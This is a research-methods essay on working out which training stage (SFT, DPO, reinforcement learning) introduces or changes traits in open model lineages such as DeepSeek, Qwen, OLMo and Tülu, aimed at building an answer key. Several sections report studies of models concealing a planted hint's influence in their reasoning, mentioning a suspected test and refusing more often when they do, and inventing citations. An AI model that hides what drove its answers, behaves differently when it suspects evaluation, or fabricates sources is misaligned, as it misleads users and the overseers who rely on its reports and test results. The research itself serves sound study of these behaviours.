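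Reinforcement learning can therefore explain the increase in self-reflection in R1-Zero, but not its first appearance in that lineage. An answer key should record the effect as "amplified", note that its size depends on the measure, and distinguish use of the word "wait" from actual rechecking.

R1 needs its own entry in the key. Its direct parent, Dev3, had just gone through SFT on reasoning traces, which is enough to make a model use "wait". DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, and Kou and colleagues found that "wait" went from less than 0.01 to 3.25 occurrences per thousand tokens. A guesser who attributes R1's "wait" to reinforcement learning would be describing R1-Zero, and would probably be wrong about which stage put the word into R1. The key needs to specify in advance whether the question is about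 R1 or R1-Zero, or two people could give the same guess different scores.

### Language mixing

R1-Zero sometimes switches between Chinese and English while reasoning. Guo and colleagues suggest that this reflects V3-Base's mostly Chinese and English training data. When training R1, they added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. To test the reward, they ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept language consistency from gradually declining, but slightly reduced coding performance.

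Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, identify RLVR as the training stage responsible for language mixing. Their measurements on DeepSeek's models don't support this well. V3-Base switched languages on 32.2% of mathematics problems given in Chinese, R1-Zero on 10.9% and R1 on 27.1%. Only the step from V3-Base to R1-Zero isolates reinforcement learning, and the rate fell in that step. R1 also mixed languages more than R1-Zero, despite its language-consistency reward.

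Li and colleagues set V3-Base aside because it often rambled into irrelevant text. They suggest that greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, lowered R1-Zero's rate of language mixing. Guo and colleagues avoid greedy decoding because it makes long reasoning more repetitive and results more variable between checkpoints. Checkpoints from another model's reinforcement learning run give better support for Li and colleagues' claim, since mixing increased as training went on. DeepSeek's test of the reward also supports it. Both are evidence about what reinforcement learning can do, but the origin of R1-Zero's mixing remains unsettled.

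### What a Qwen base and instruct pair can measure

For many Qwen models, outsiders have only a base checkpoint and a finished instruct model, so they have to treat all of post-training as one step. For Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues describe that step as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Kou and colleagues found that the Qwen3-8B base model never wrote "wait" in their sample, while the finished model wrote it 3.93 times per thousand tokens. Post-training clearly introduced the word, but we can't tell from these two models alone whether SFT or reinforcement learning was responsible.

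Models that other groups have trained from Qwen bases can help separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. At least two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B had only one kind of post-training. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had only SFT and wrote "wait" often. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B had only reinforcement learning and wrote it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, although its accuracy on the same mathematics test rose from 10.8% to 91.4%. Similar reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3 bases also mostly left the word rare, so SFT is the likelier source in Qwen3-8B. This evidence is indirect because none of these groups used Qwen's own data or settings.

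Some finished models, including Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8-27B, don't even have a released base model. Kou and colleagues found 0.91 occurrences of "wait" per thousand tokens in Qwen3.8-27B's output, but without its base model, nobody can tell whether post-training raised that rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Post-training can have opposite effects on different model sizes in the same family, so it is unsafe to assume that an effect measured at one size holds at another. In Qwen3.5, a slightly older generation, post-training made "wait" less frequent in the 0.8B and 2B models and more frequent in the 4B and 9B models.

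### How reliable the "base" label is

Liu and colleagues gave several base models questions with no chat template or other formatting, to test whether they would continue the text instead of answering. The Qwen2.5 models they tried answered 100% of the time, and did better without a template than with one. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably with a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one, and they call it "a nearly pure base model". Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model responds to a request for citations much as a post-trained model does.

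Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% accuracy with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. That would make a base model behave as if it had been through SFT, even without a separate SFT stage.

The choice of prompt template can distort the measured effect of the next training stage. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% without a template and 7.9% with DeepSeek's, and reinforcement learning brought it to roughly 40% in either case. The gain from reinforcement learning is about 7 points when measured without a template and about 32 with DeepSeek's. Much of the larger gain comes from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

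The same problem affects behavioral traits. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already verified and backtracked often before reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning barely changed those rates. To a researcher who tested only Qwen2.5, it would seem to have little effect on such behaviors, but the Mistral result suggests a large effect.

The published accounts of pretraining data support some caution about both families:

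- For Qwen2.5-Math, Liu and colleagues report that pretraining included question-and-answer data from chat models. Zeng and colleagues say that Qwen2.5 pretraining made extensive use of synthetic data, meaning text written by models.
- For Qwen3, Kou and colleagues cite the developers' description of a pretraining stage with a larger share of reasoning and synthetic data. They could not determine whether it included reasoning traces.
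- For Qwen3.5, Kou and colleagues found that all four bases they tested already wrote "wait" about once or twice per thousand tokens. A rate like that suggests reasoning-style text in pretraining, but doesn't identify the source.
- For V3-Base, Guo and colleagues state that DeepSeek used only ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data on purpose. They also acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematics and code data exposed the model to a significant amount of reasoning.

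Even a "nearly pure" base can therefore have learned assistant-like habits from the web. Choosing a base older than the suspected source is a partial safeguard. Guo and colleagues did this with Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruct version. The gain can't come from imitating o1's outputs, though the base could still have learned from earlier chat models.

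### Which attributions each release can confirm

The table lists the comparisons that outsiders can run on a new trait. "Confirm" here means locating a change, not finding its cause.

| Comparison | Training in between | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base to R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | The effect of that stage |
| V3-Base to V3 | SFT and reinforcement learning | Their combined effect |
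| V3-Base to R1 | Second SFT and final reinforcement learning | Their combined effect |
| R1-Zero to R1 | No direct descent | No stage effect |
| Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | The effect of that SFT |
| Qwen2.5-32B to Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Another group's reinforcement learning | The effect of that run, but not of Qwen's own |
| Qwen2.5-32B to its instruct model | All of Qwen's post-training | The combined effect |
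| Qwen3.8-27B alone | Unknown | Whether the finished model has the trait |

None of these comparisons can confirm that pretraining on ordinary text introduced a trait, because neither developer released the earlier checkpoints needed to rule out assistant-style data as the source.

Qwen2.5-32B is still useful for a small blind test because it has one descendant trained only by SFT and another trained only by reinforcement learning. A guesser could try to infer from a trait which kind of training a model had received. That would be easier than identifying a stage within a longer sequence. The two descendants also differ in training data, so a correct guess might depend on recognizing DeepSeek's writing style.

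## Writing probes that every checkpoint can answer

A probe has to use the same question for every checkpoint in a lineage, but a base model may continue the question instead of answering it, while a post-trained model normally gets its prompts in a chat template. If a researcher uses each model's usual format and subtracts one score from another, the difference combines any change in the trait with the shift from continuing text to answering questions.

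Suppose a base model gives usable answers to 40% of prompts and shows the trait in half of those answers. After SFT, it gives usable answers to every prompt. If half of those answers still show the trait, the rate over all prompts rises from 20% to 50%, even though the rate among usable answers hasn't changed. A probe should therefore record both the share of usable answers and the rate of the trait among them at each checkpoint.

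Giving every model the chat template doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts, so it received plain text while the instruct version received the template. On introspective questions, the rate for the word "philosophy" was below 9% in the base model and 34% in the instruct model. That gap combines the effects of post-training and the template, which can't be separated using those two numbers alone.

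### Four formats

The simplest option is raw completion, in which the researcher writes text whose natural continuation is the answer, such as a question followed by "A:". The wording still needs care. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids sentences like "I believe the answer is B" with the Llama 3.1 8B base model, because a model only learns in post-training that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. It uses the same pronoun-free wording with the instruct model to keep the phrasing constant.

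A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question to show a base model what an answer looks like, but the examples can also teach it the trait being tested. To limit this, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) places the same six worked records before every question, for both base and post-trained models, and draws them from rules that the test never uses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B base models three examples in two versions, one with lists and other formatting and one without. Because the later checkpoints received no examples, they treated the base model as a reference point and did not calculate differences between its results and those of later checkpoints.

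*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) left base models out of its stage comparison for the same reason and tested them separately with plain completion, few-shot prompts and prompts that imitate an assistant. Some of these prompts were enough to make a base model's answers as repetitive as an instruct model's. The choice of prompt can therefore determine whether a trait seems to begin in pretraining or in SFT.

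A third option is to give every checkpoint the same plain-text string, with no chat template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which uses models' outputs to infer which models are related, was 1–3% more accurate when its instruct models received prompts without their templates. The drawback is that plain text is unusual input for a model trained on chats.

The last option is to use the chat template for every checkpoint, including the base. This matches how people use the finished model, and some base models can answer in it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions in both plain text and a chat template. Both formats ended with "Answer:", which was placed at the start of the model's own turn in the chat version. The OLMo 2 7B base model answered single questions in the chat template, but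 it stopped replying with a letter when the user sent a second message, so they had to drop it from that part of the study.

### Why to run two formats

No single format suits every checkpoint, so the safest design runs all of them in shared plain text, runs the post-trained ones again in their chat template, and reports both sets of results. The difference that a researcher would get from each model's usual format then splits into two parts:

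r(SFT, chat) − r(base, plain) = [r(SFT, plain) − r(base, plain)] + [r(SFT, chat) − r(SFT, plain)]

The first bracket is the effect of training, with the format held constant, and the second is the effect of the template on the trained model.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) used this design on eight pairs of base and instruct models, treating all of post-training as a single step. When asked about themselves, the base models gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12% of replies. The instruct models did so in 36% of replies in plain text and 53% with the template. Of the 41-point rise, 24 points came with the change in weights and 17 with the template.

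The rate of claims of feelings or experiences was 5.5% in the base models. In the instruct models, it was 15% in plain text and 1% with the template. Post-training therefore appears to nearly triple such claims when plain text is used throughout, but to suppress them when each model is tested only in its usual format.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) shows the same problem stage by stage in OLMo 2 1B. In the main experiment, Šekrst prompted the base model in plain text and the later checkpoints with chat templates. Šekrst then reran the later checkpoints in plain text. In the table, "final" is the Instruct model, which comes after reinforcement learning.

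| Measure | Format | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to itself as an AI | Plain text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Refers to itself as an AI | Chat template | Not run | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Says yes to direct questions about itself, such as whether it is conscious | Plain text | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Says yes to direct questions about itself, such as whether it is conscious | Chat template | Not run | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

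DPO halved the rate of affirmative answers with the chat template but hardly changed it in plain text. An answer key that lists "DPO suppressed claims of consciousness" would be correct only for the chat format, so each entry needs to include the format. The chat results matter more for a blind test meant to prepare for closed chat products.

Despite the plain-text results, training did change the weights. Šekrst also gave every checkpoint the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" as plain text and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. The share for "feelings" rose from 0.1% in the base model to 24.6% after SFT, and the template can't explain that rise because the input was the same for every checkpoint. Šekrst interprets this to mean that training taught the model how an assistant describes itself, and that the template mostly determines when the model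 describes itself that way.

Format matters less for some traits. Yao and colleagues found that the template neither created nor removed the sycophancy they measured, though it changed how firmly some models held their answers. Researchers have to check how much format matters for each trait.

### The One-Word Census

A very short answer avoids many of these difficulties. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, used 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The trait is conformity, meaning how closely a model's choices match those of other models. Parikh sent each prompt eight times to 105 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model should always choose its likeliest token.)

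To score the replies, a script puts each one in lower case, removes punctuation, keeps the last word, merges plurals and spelling variants, and then looks for exact matches. In a pilot with free-form answers, Parikh had compared the replies using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. That method picked out Ernie 4.5 as the most distinctive model, but mostly because its answers were wordy and formatted differently. When answers were limited to one word, Ernie's were more typical than those of most models.

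Each answer a receives a surprisal score, in bits:

s(a) = −log₂[(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here count(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave to the prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers, including those of the model being scored. Suppose the other models gave 840 answers, 798 of them "oak", and V is 20. "Oak" scores about 0.1 bits, while a tree that no other model named scores about 9.7. Without the added 1, the second score would be infinite. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models.

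Parikh then ran open checkpoints locally, collected 20 answers per prompt, and scored them against the 105 models. "Match" is the share of answers that agreed with the other models' most common choice.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Surprisal | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Match | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Surprisal | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
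| OLMo 3 7B | Match | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Surprisal | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Match | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three models, the largest move toward the common answers came between the base model and SFT. At 32B, this move accounts for 3.44 of the 3.73 bits. The later stages changed little, and in Tülu 3 they moved the model slightly away from the common answers. The Olmo figures may cover two SFT runs. Parikh mentions tool-use examples in the SFT data, which suggests that the figures come from the Instruct branch, where Think SFT comes first.

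The base models answered as raw completions, so part of that first step is simply learning to reply with a suitable word.

### Separating preference from the ability to answer

To separate the two, Parikh looked at the models' logits, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token. Logits show which of several candidate answers a model scores highest, even if it would never produce any of them as a reply. For each category, Parikh compared about six of the other models' top answers.

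The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. At 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the top-ranked answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%. The preference was therefore mostly present in the base model, and the answer key should describe SFT as amplifying conformity rather than introducing it. The formats still differed slightly, since the base model was given a plain question-and-answer layout and the later checkpoints a chat turn.

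One specific answer did first appear after SFT. When asked to "pick a word", the 32B base model never said "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. The SFT checkpoint said it in 14% of its answers, the DPO checkpoint in 7% and the final model in 2%. The key therefore needs separate entries for general conformity and for this word, as it did for rechecking and "wait".

A logit readout is only useful if it matches what the model writes. Yao and colleagues checked this by letting each model continue the text, and the written letter agreed with the readout at least 98.5% of the time in nearly every case. The main exception was the Mistral base model, which sometimes wrote no letter.

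Outsiders can rarely use this method on closed models. Most APIs return only text, or probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, and a candidate outside that short list gets no score. Models that reason before they answer are also harder to score, because their first token isn't the answer. Logits can help build the answer key, but the blind test has to rely on text. The closest text-only substitute is to sample each prompt many times and calculate rates among the usable answers, though this misses preferences too weak to appear in the sample.

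### Effects of serving and decoding

In Parikh's tests, the final Nemotron 3.5 Lightning checkpoint scored 3.57 bits when run locally and 1.90 bits through the API. The most common answer was the same in only 58 of 96 categories. The gap of 1.67 bits is more than four times the largest DPO or RL effect in the stage table. Parikh ran the local copy with its weights compressed to 8-bit precision, but did not isolate the cause of the gap. Because of this gap, Parikh compares checkpoints only with others from the same lineage, run the same way.

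Default reasoning settings may contribute to such gaps. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. An outsider who compared a reasoning model with an older one that answers immediately could mistake the effect of a product setting for an effect of training.

Requesting the same temperature doesn't guarantee the same sampling. Parikh requested a temperature of 0 and counted a route as obeying the setting only if the variety of its answers fell by a minimum amount. Of the 105 routes, 47 failed this check, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. A model whose answers were already very uniform could fail without ignoring the request.

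Temperature can change how large a training effect appears. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model and scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits at the usual temperature. At temperature 0, they scored 1.48 and 2.03, so about two-thirds of the gap came from V3.2's wider sampling. If a provider ignores the temperature setting, Parikh suggests scoring only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt, which depends less on sampling.

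Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Models asked to name "a gemstone" said "diamond" 30% of the time. In a rerun that asked 44 of those models for "a precious stone", they said "diamond" 88% of the time. A blind test should therefore use exactly the same prompts as its answer key.

### A probe that misled

Dhoot's study of hints in OLMo 3, posted on LessWrong, shows what can happen when a base model fails to answer in the expected form. Dhoot placed a wrong answer in a block of metadata above each exam question, then measured how often the model gave that answer and, when it did, whether its written reasoning concealed the hint's influence. Gemini 3 Flash judged the replies. Dhoot tested the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints on 100 questions, with 20 attempts at each.

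The base model followed the hint in about one attempt in ten and had the highest concealment rate of the four. On the numbers alone, pretraining seems to produce a secretive model that SFT makes more honest. Dhoot then read the replies that the judge had marked as concealing:

- In 6%, the model gave the planted letter with no reasoning at all.
- In 9%, it gave the letter first and wrote the reasoning afterwards.
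- In 85%, it wrote at great length, often repeating the question, without ever discussing the metadata.

None of these is evidence that the model was hiding anything. The scoring rule treated every reply as reasoning followed by an answer, and counted any failure to mention the hint as concealment. A third category for replies without usable reasoning would have prevented this error.

The later checkpoints write proper reasoning, so the comparisons between them are more informative. After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often as the base model, the highest rate of any checkpoint. It concealed the hint's influence in only 43% of those cases. It often worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and gave the planted answer anyway. DPO lowered the follow rate slightly and raised concealment above 50%. The DPO checkpoint often changed a step in the arithmetic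 or reinterpreted the question so that the planted answer seemed to follow. RLVR brought the follow rate to its lowest level and left concealment about the same.

The key could therefore record that DPO increased concealment in this lineage. It should not record that SFT reduced it, even though the drop from the base model to SFT was the largest change Dhoot measured. Checkpoints are hard to compare because concealment counts only replies that follow the hint, and each checkpoint follows it on a different set of attempts. Dhoot compared results question by question to reduce this problem, and a smaller test on GPQA showed a similar overall pattern.

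### Controls

Every checkpoint should be able to answer the questions in the probe. Dhoot kept only questions that the base model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. On a question with ten options, a model that guesses would pass this check about 5% of the time, so requiring half of a larger number of attempts would be stricter. Qiu and colleagues removed irrelevant and incomplete replies, which left 263 of 300 prompts for their stage comparison. The final set should be the same for every checkpoint. If the questions are filtered separately for each one, the trait's rate may change because the questions differ. The remaining questions will be easier than average, which limits how widely the result applies.

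Raw counts also rise with reply length, as may have happened with R1-Zero's reflective words. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by counting features such as list items per 100 words. Researchers can also compare replies of similar length, as Naboulsi did in the citation study. Cutting every reply at the same point is easier but can omit relevant text. Šekrst kept only the first 300 characters, and about 70% of replies from the DPO and final checkpoints reached that limit, so any doubt the model expressed later wasn't counted.

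People need to check a sample of the judge's labels. Maczan had Claude Opus 4.8 score 9,600 replies and hand-labelled 87 of them. The two sets of labels agreed perfectly on disclaimers, which Maczan attributes to how obvious disclaimers are. But the 87 replies came from 24 combinations of model and format, an average of fewer than four each. For a stage comparison, the sample should include enough replies from every checkpoint, because a judge that labels fluent answers correctly may mislabel a base model's rambling.

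Simple keyword rules need the same check. Šekrst found that an earlier script had labelled most of the replies from their first sentence alone. Applying the rules to the full saved text changed about 8% of the labels for the later OLMo checkpoints and 20% for the base model. An error that affects some stages more than others can create a stage effect by itself, so Šekrst rescored everything with one rule.

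Finally, researchers should set every sampling option explicitly. Qiu and colleagues fixed the temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. Šekrst fixed the temperature but left top-p at each model's default, so the checkpoints may not have sampled in the same way. The limit on reply length, numerical precision and reasoning mode also need to match across checkpoints. Some chat templates silently insert a default system prompt, so it's worth saving the exact text each checkpoint received.

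## Finding the stage at which a trait changes

To build the answer key, a researcher calculates every stage effect in the lineage. Number the checkpoints along one line of descent from 0, the base model, to n, the finished model, and write p(k) for the trait's rate at checkpoint k. The effect of stage k is

E(k) = p(k) − p(k−1)

and the effects add up to the total change:

E(1) + E(2) + … + E(n) = p(n) − p(0)

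Every rate in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out of the sum. So comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't reveal a fall followed by an equal rise.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge sources, measured how strongly a description of a source's methods affected Olmo 3's judgments. The effect was 0.61 after SFT, 0.50 after DPO and 0.61 after RLVR, each with a margin of about 0.02, so comparing only the SFT and final checkpoints would miss the drop. Even people with results from every stage can miss a dip. The paper describes a related score, for telling coherent methods from incoherent ones, as rising monotonically from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61 after Olmo 3.1's longer RLVR run, but the score fell to 0.39 after DPO.

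### A rule for assigning labels

The answer key needs labels as well as numerical stage effects, so that each guess can be marked right or wrong. The researcher should set the rule for assigning labels before running any probe, since a rule chosen afterwards can be fitted to the results. The rule needs a floor, below which the trait counts as absent, and a minimum change required for a label. The version below uses a floor of 2% and a minimum change of 5 percentage points, though suitable values depend on the trait.

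| Label for a stage | Condition |
|---|---|
| Introduced | The parent's 95% interval lies below 2%, and the rate rises by at least 5 points |
| Amplified | The parent's interval reaches 2% or higher, and the rate rises by at least 5 points |
| Suppressed | The rate falls by at least 5 points |
| No change | The effect's 95% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points |
| Unresolved | Anything else |

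The first three labels also require the effect's 95% interval to exclude zero. "Mixed" describes the trait across the whole lineage and applies when at least one stage raised the trait and at least one suppressed it. A mixed trait still needs a label for each stage.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* provides an example of the rule. It counted how often OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt, out of 400 attempts at each checkpoint. The margins below treat the checkpoints as independent samples.

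| Stage | Failures before | Failures after | Effect, in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 194 | 58 | −34.0 ± 6.0 | Suppressed |
| DPO | 58 | 49 | −2.3 ± 4.7 | Unresolved |
| RLVR | 49 | 48 | −0.3 ± 4.5 | No change |

The effects of DPO and RLVR are both indistinguishable from zero, but they should be labeled differently. The data rule out a 5-point change at RLVR, but DPO could have lowered the failure rate by as much as 7 points.

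"Introduced" is the hardest label to justify. If a trait appears in none of N independent answers, its true rate could be as high as about 3/N, so a researcher needs more than 150 answers to put the rate below 2%. Even then, the parent may have had the trait at a rate too low to detect, as with the Qwen3 base model that almost never wrote "wait".

A large key will also contain some effects that are due to chance. Ten traits and three stages give 30 comparisons, and one or two of their 95% intervals would exclude zero even if training had changed nothing. Requiring the minimum change removes some of these, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes most of the rest.

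### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3.1 Think 32B

Reasoning models sometimes write, before answering, that the request may be a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked these statements through Olmo's training in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. They built on *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. The earlier study found such statements in roughly 3–6% of responses, and models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often in those responses. The rate of such statements nearly doubled from Olmo 3 Think 32B to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which differ only in the length of their RLVR stage.

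Researchers disagree about whether the statements cause the refusals. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom found in the Goodfire study that the statements raised refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on the Fortress safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found them to have little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks.

Bharadwaj and Kirk sampled eight responses at every checkpoint to each of 444 harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and agent-misuse scenarios from five safety benchmarks, including Fortress. They gave the reasoning to a judge model with the Goodfire study's instructions, and counted a response if the judge could quote a passage that considered whether the prompt might be a test.

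| Stage | Checkpoints measured | Rate of test-awareness statements |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Five | About 1.2% of written-out reasoning at the end |
| SFT | Several | High throughout, with a slight decline |
| DPO | One | Much lower than after SFT |
| RLVR | Ten, from step 50 to step 2,300 | Rises by about half on average, and by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress |

Under the rule above, SFT introduced the trait, DPO suppressed it and RLVR amplified it, so the trait is mixed. The "introduced" label depends on the rate in SFT's direct parent, the released base model. The 1.2% was measured at the end of pretraining, before Olmo's developers added thinking traces during mid-training. The key should therefore use the base model's rate, which Bharadwaj and Kirk also describe as low.

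Evaluation awareness first appeared at SFT and last increased during RLVR, so either stage is a defensible answer to which one is "responsible" for the trait in the finished model. The answer key has to specify whether the guesser should name the stage that introduced the trait, the one that changed it most, or the last one that raised it.

Eight responses to one prompt also carry less information than responses to eight different prompts, because they tend to agree. With m responses per prompt and a correlation ρ between them, N responses are worth about

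N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk estimate an effective sample of about 200 for each benchmark at each checkpoint. Most of the benchmarks contributed 100 prompts, or 800 responses, so ρ is about 0.43. For a rate near 50%, this doubles the margin of error from 3.5 to 6.9 points. Adding prompts would narrow it more than adding the same number of responses to existing prompts.

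### What the training data explains, and what it doesn't

To see why the stages had different effects, Bharadwaj and Kirk ran the same judge on training responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. It flagged 21% of the SFT responses, which DeepSeek R1 wrote. In the DPO data, it flagged 8% of the chosen responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones.

The SFT figure fits the result, since about a fifth of the responses the model learned to imitate mention a possible test. The DPO figures are puzzling because the trait's rate fell even though the trait was more common in the responses DPO favors. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because the model learned from chosen responses that mentioned testing less often than the SFT responses had.

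A reader objected to this explanation in the comments on *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. DPO learns from the contrast between two responses, so in a simple model the absolute rate shouldn't matter. Suppose the trait appears independently in a share c of chosen responses and r of rejected ones, and the model has a single adjustable probability p of showing it. Only pairs in which one response has the trait and the other lacks it affect p. Training then settles where

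β[logit(p after) − logit(p before)] = ln{c(1 − r) / [r(1 − c)]}

Here logit(p) is ln[p / (1 − p)], and β is a positive setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. With c = 0.08 and r = 0.016, pairs that favor the trait outnumber pairs that oppose it by more than five to one. The right-hand side is positive, so p should rise.

The objection is convincing, but it doesn't explain the fall. The commenter suggests that the effect may depend on the prompt, or that DPO reinforced some other feature of whole responses that correlates with fewer mentions of testing. In addition, the datasets that Bharadwaj and Kirk name are labelled 7B, while the checkpoints are 32B. The key's DPO entry should therefore be based on the measured rates, and a prediction from the training data would probably have had the wrong sign.

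Ai2 released only one checkpoint from the DPO stage, so nobody outside Ai2 can tell whether the rate fell steadily, dropped at once, or happened to be low in the version Ai2 kept. The RLVR checkpoint at step 50 is a partial check, since its weights have had little time to move away from those of the DPO model.

The beginning of SFT had a similar gap, because the rate was already high at the earliest checkpoint that Bharadwaj and Kirk measured. To fill it, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of Ai2's recipe and saves a checkpoint every 25 steps, so researchers can see how quickly the statements appear. Researchers can't analyze the RLVR data in a similar way, because Ai2 did not release the responses the model wrote during that stage.

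Another commenter found a note in the project's files indicating that different judge models had scored different stages, which could have produced some of the jump from the base model to SFT. The reply was that the note was out of date and that one judge, GPT-5 mini, had scored every stage in the published results. An answer key should name the judge for each checkpoint.

What the judge was counting is also somewhat unclear. It flagged passages such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", which could describe a user attempting a jailbreak rather than a researcher running an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated. The entry in the key should therefore be "mentions a possible test when given a harmful request", and a guess about another form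 of evaluation awareness needs its own entry.

Refusing more often because of a suspected test is another separate trait. To measure it, Bharadwaj and Kirk took Fortress questions that had produced both responses that mentioned testing and responses that didn't, and compared the two groups' refusal rates within each question. Pooling the questions would have exaggerated the link, because some questions make both suspicion and refusal more likely. The gap in refusal rates broadly grew during RLVR but varied a great deal, and SFT had no clear effect on it.

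### Citation fabrication and the choice of scale

Naboulsi's citation study has enough published figures to work through the arithmetic. Naboulsi pre-registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before any model answered a question. The 900 questions cover law, science and medicine. In each field, a third concern well-known sources, a third concern real but obscure ones, and a third have no real source to cite. Twelve Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints answered every question under four prompts. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was invented, and an answer with no citations did not count.

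The base models rarely cited anything, which kept their fabrication rates low. The table shows the share of answers that contained a citation.

| Lineage | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

In each lineage, SFT produced about 70% of the rise, DPO nearly all the rest, and the last stage almost none. Fabrication followed much the same pattern. A model that cites nothing can't invent a citation, so the low starting rates don't show that base models are careful about sources.

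Naboulsi reports the stage effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio divides the odds at one checkpoint by the odds at another. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10.04 times as high after SFT, 17.10 times after DPO and 17.01 times at the final checkpoint. Odds ratios multiply from stage to stage, so taking logarithms turns them into effects that add:

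| Stage | Calculation | Effect in log-odds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | ln 10.04 | 2.307 | 81% |
| DPO | ln 17.10 − ln 10.04 | 0.533 | 19% |
| Final stage | ln 17.01 − ln 17.10 | −0.005 | 0% |
| Total | ln 17.01 | 2.834 | 100% |

Naboulsi's main model instead treats the stages as equal steps and estimates that the odds of fabrication multiply by 2.41 at each one. This gives cumulative odds ratios of 2.4, 5.8 and 14.0, which badly misrepresent a large increase followed by a smaller one and then no change. Such a trend can show that fabrication rises with post-training, but an answer key needs a separate estimate for each stage.

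The 81% also depends on the scale. Applying the same odds ratios to two imaginary base rates gives different shares:

| Scale | SFT's share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Increase in the odds | 56% |
| Log-odds | 81% |
| Percentage points, from a base rate of 5% | 70% |
| Percentage points, from a base rate of 30% | 88% |

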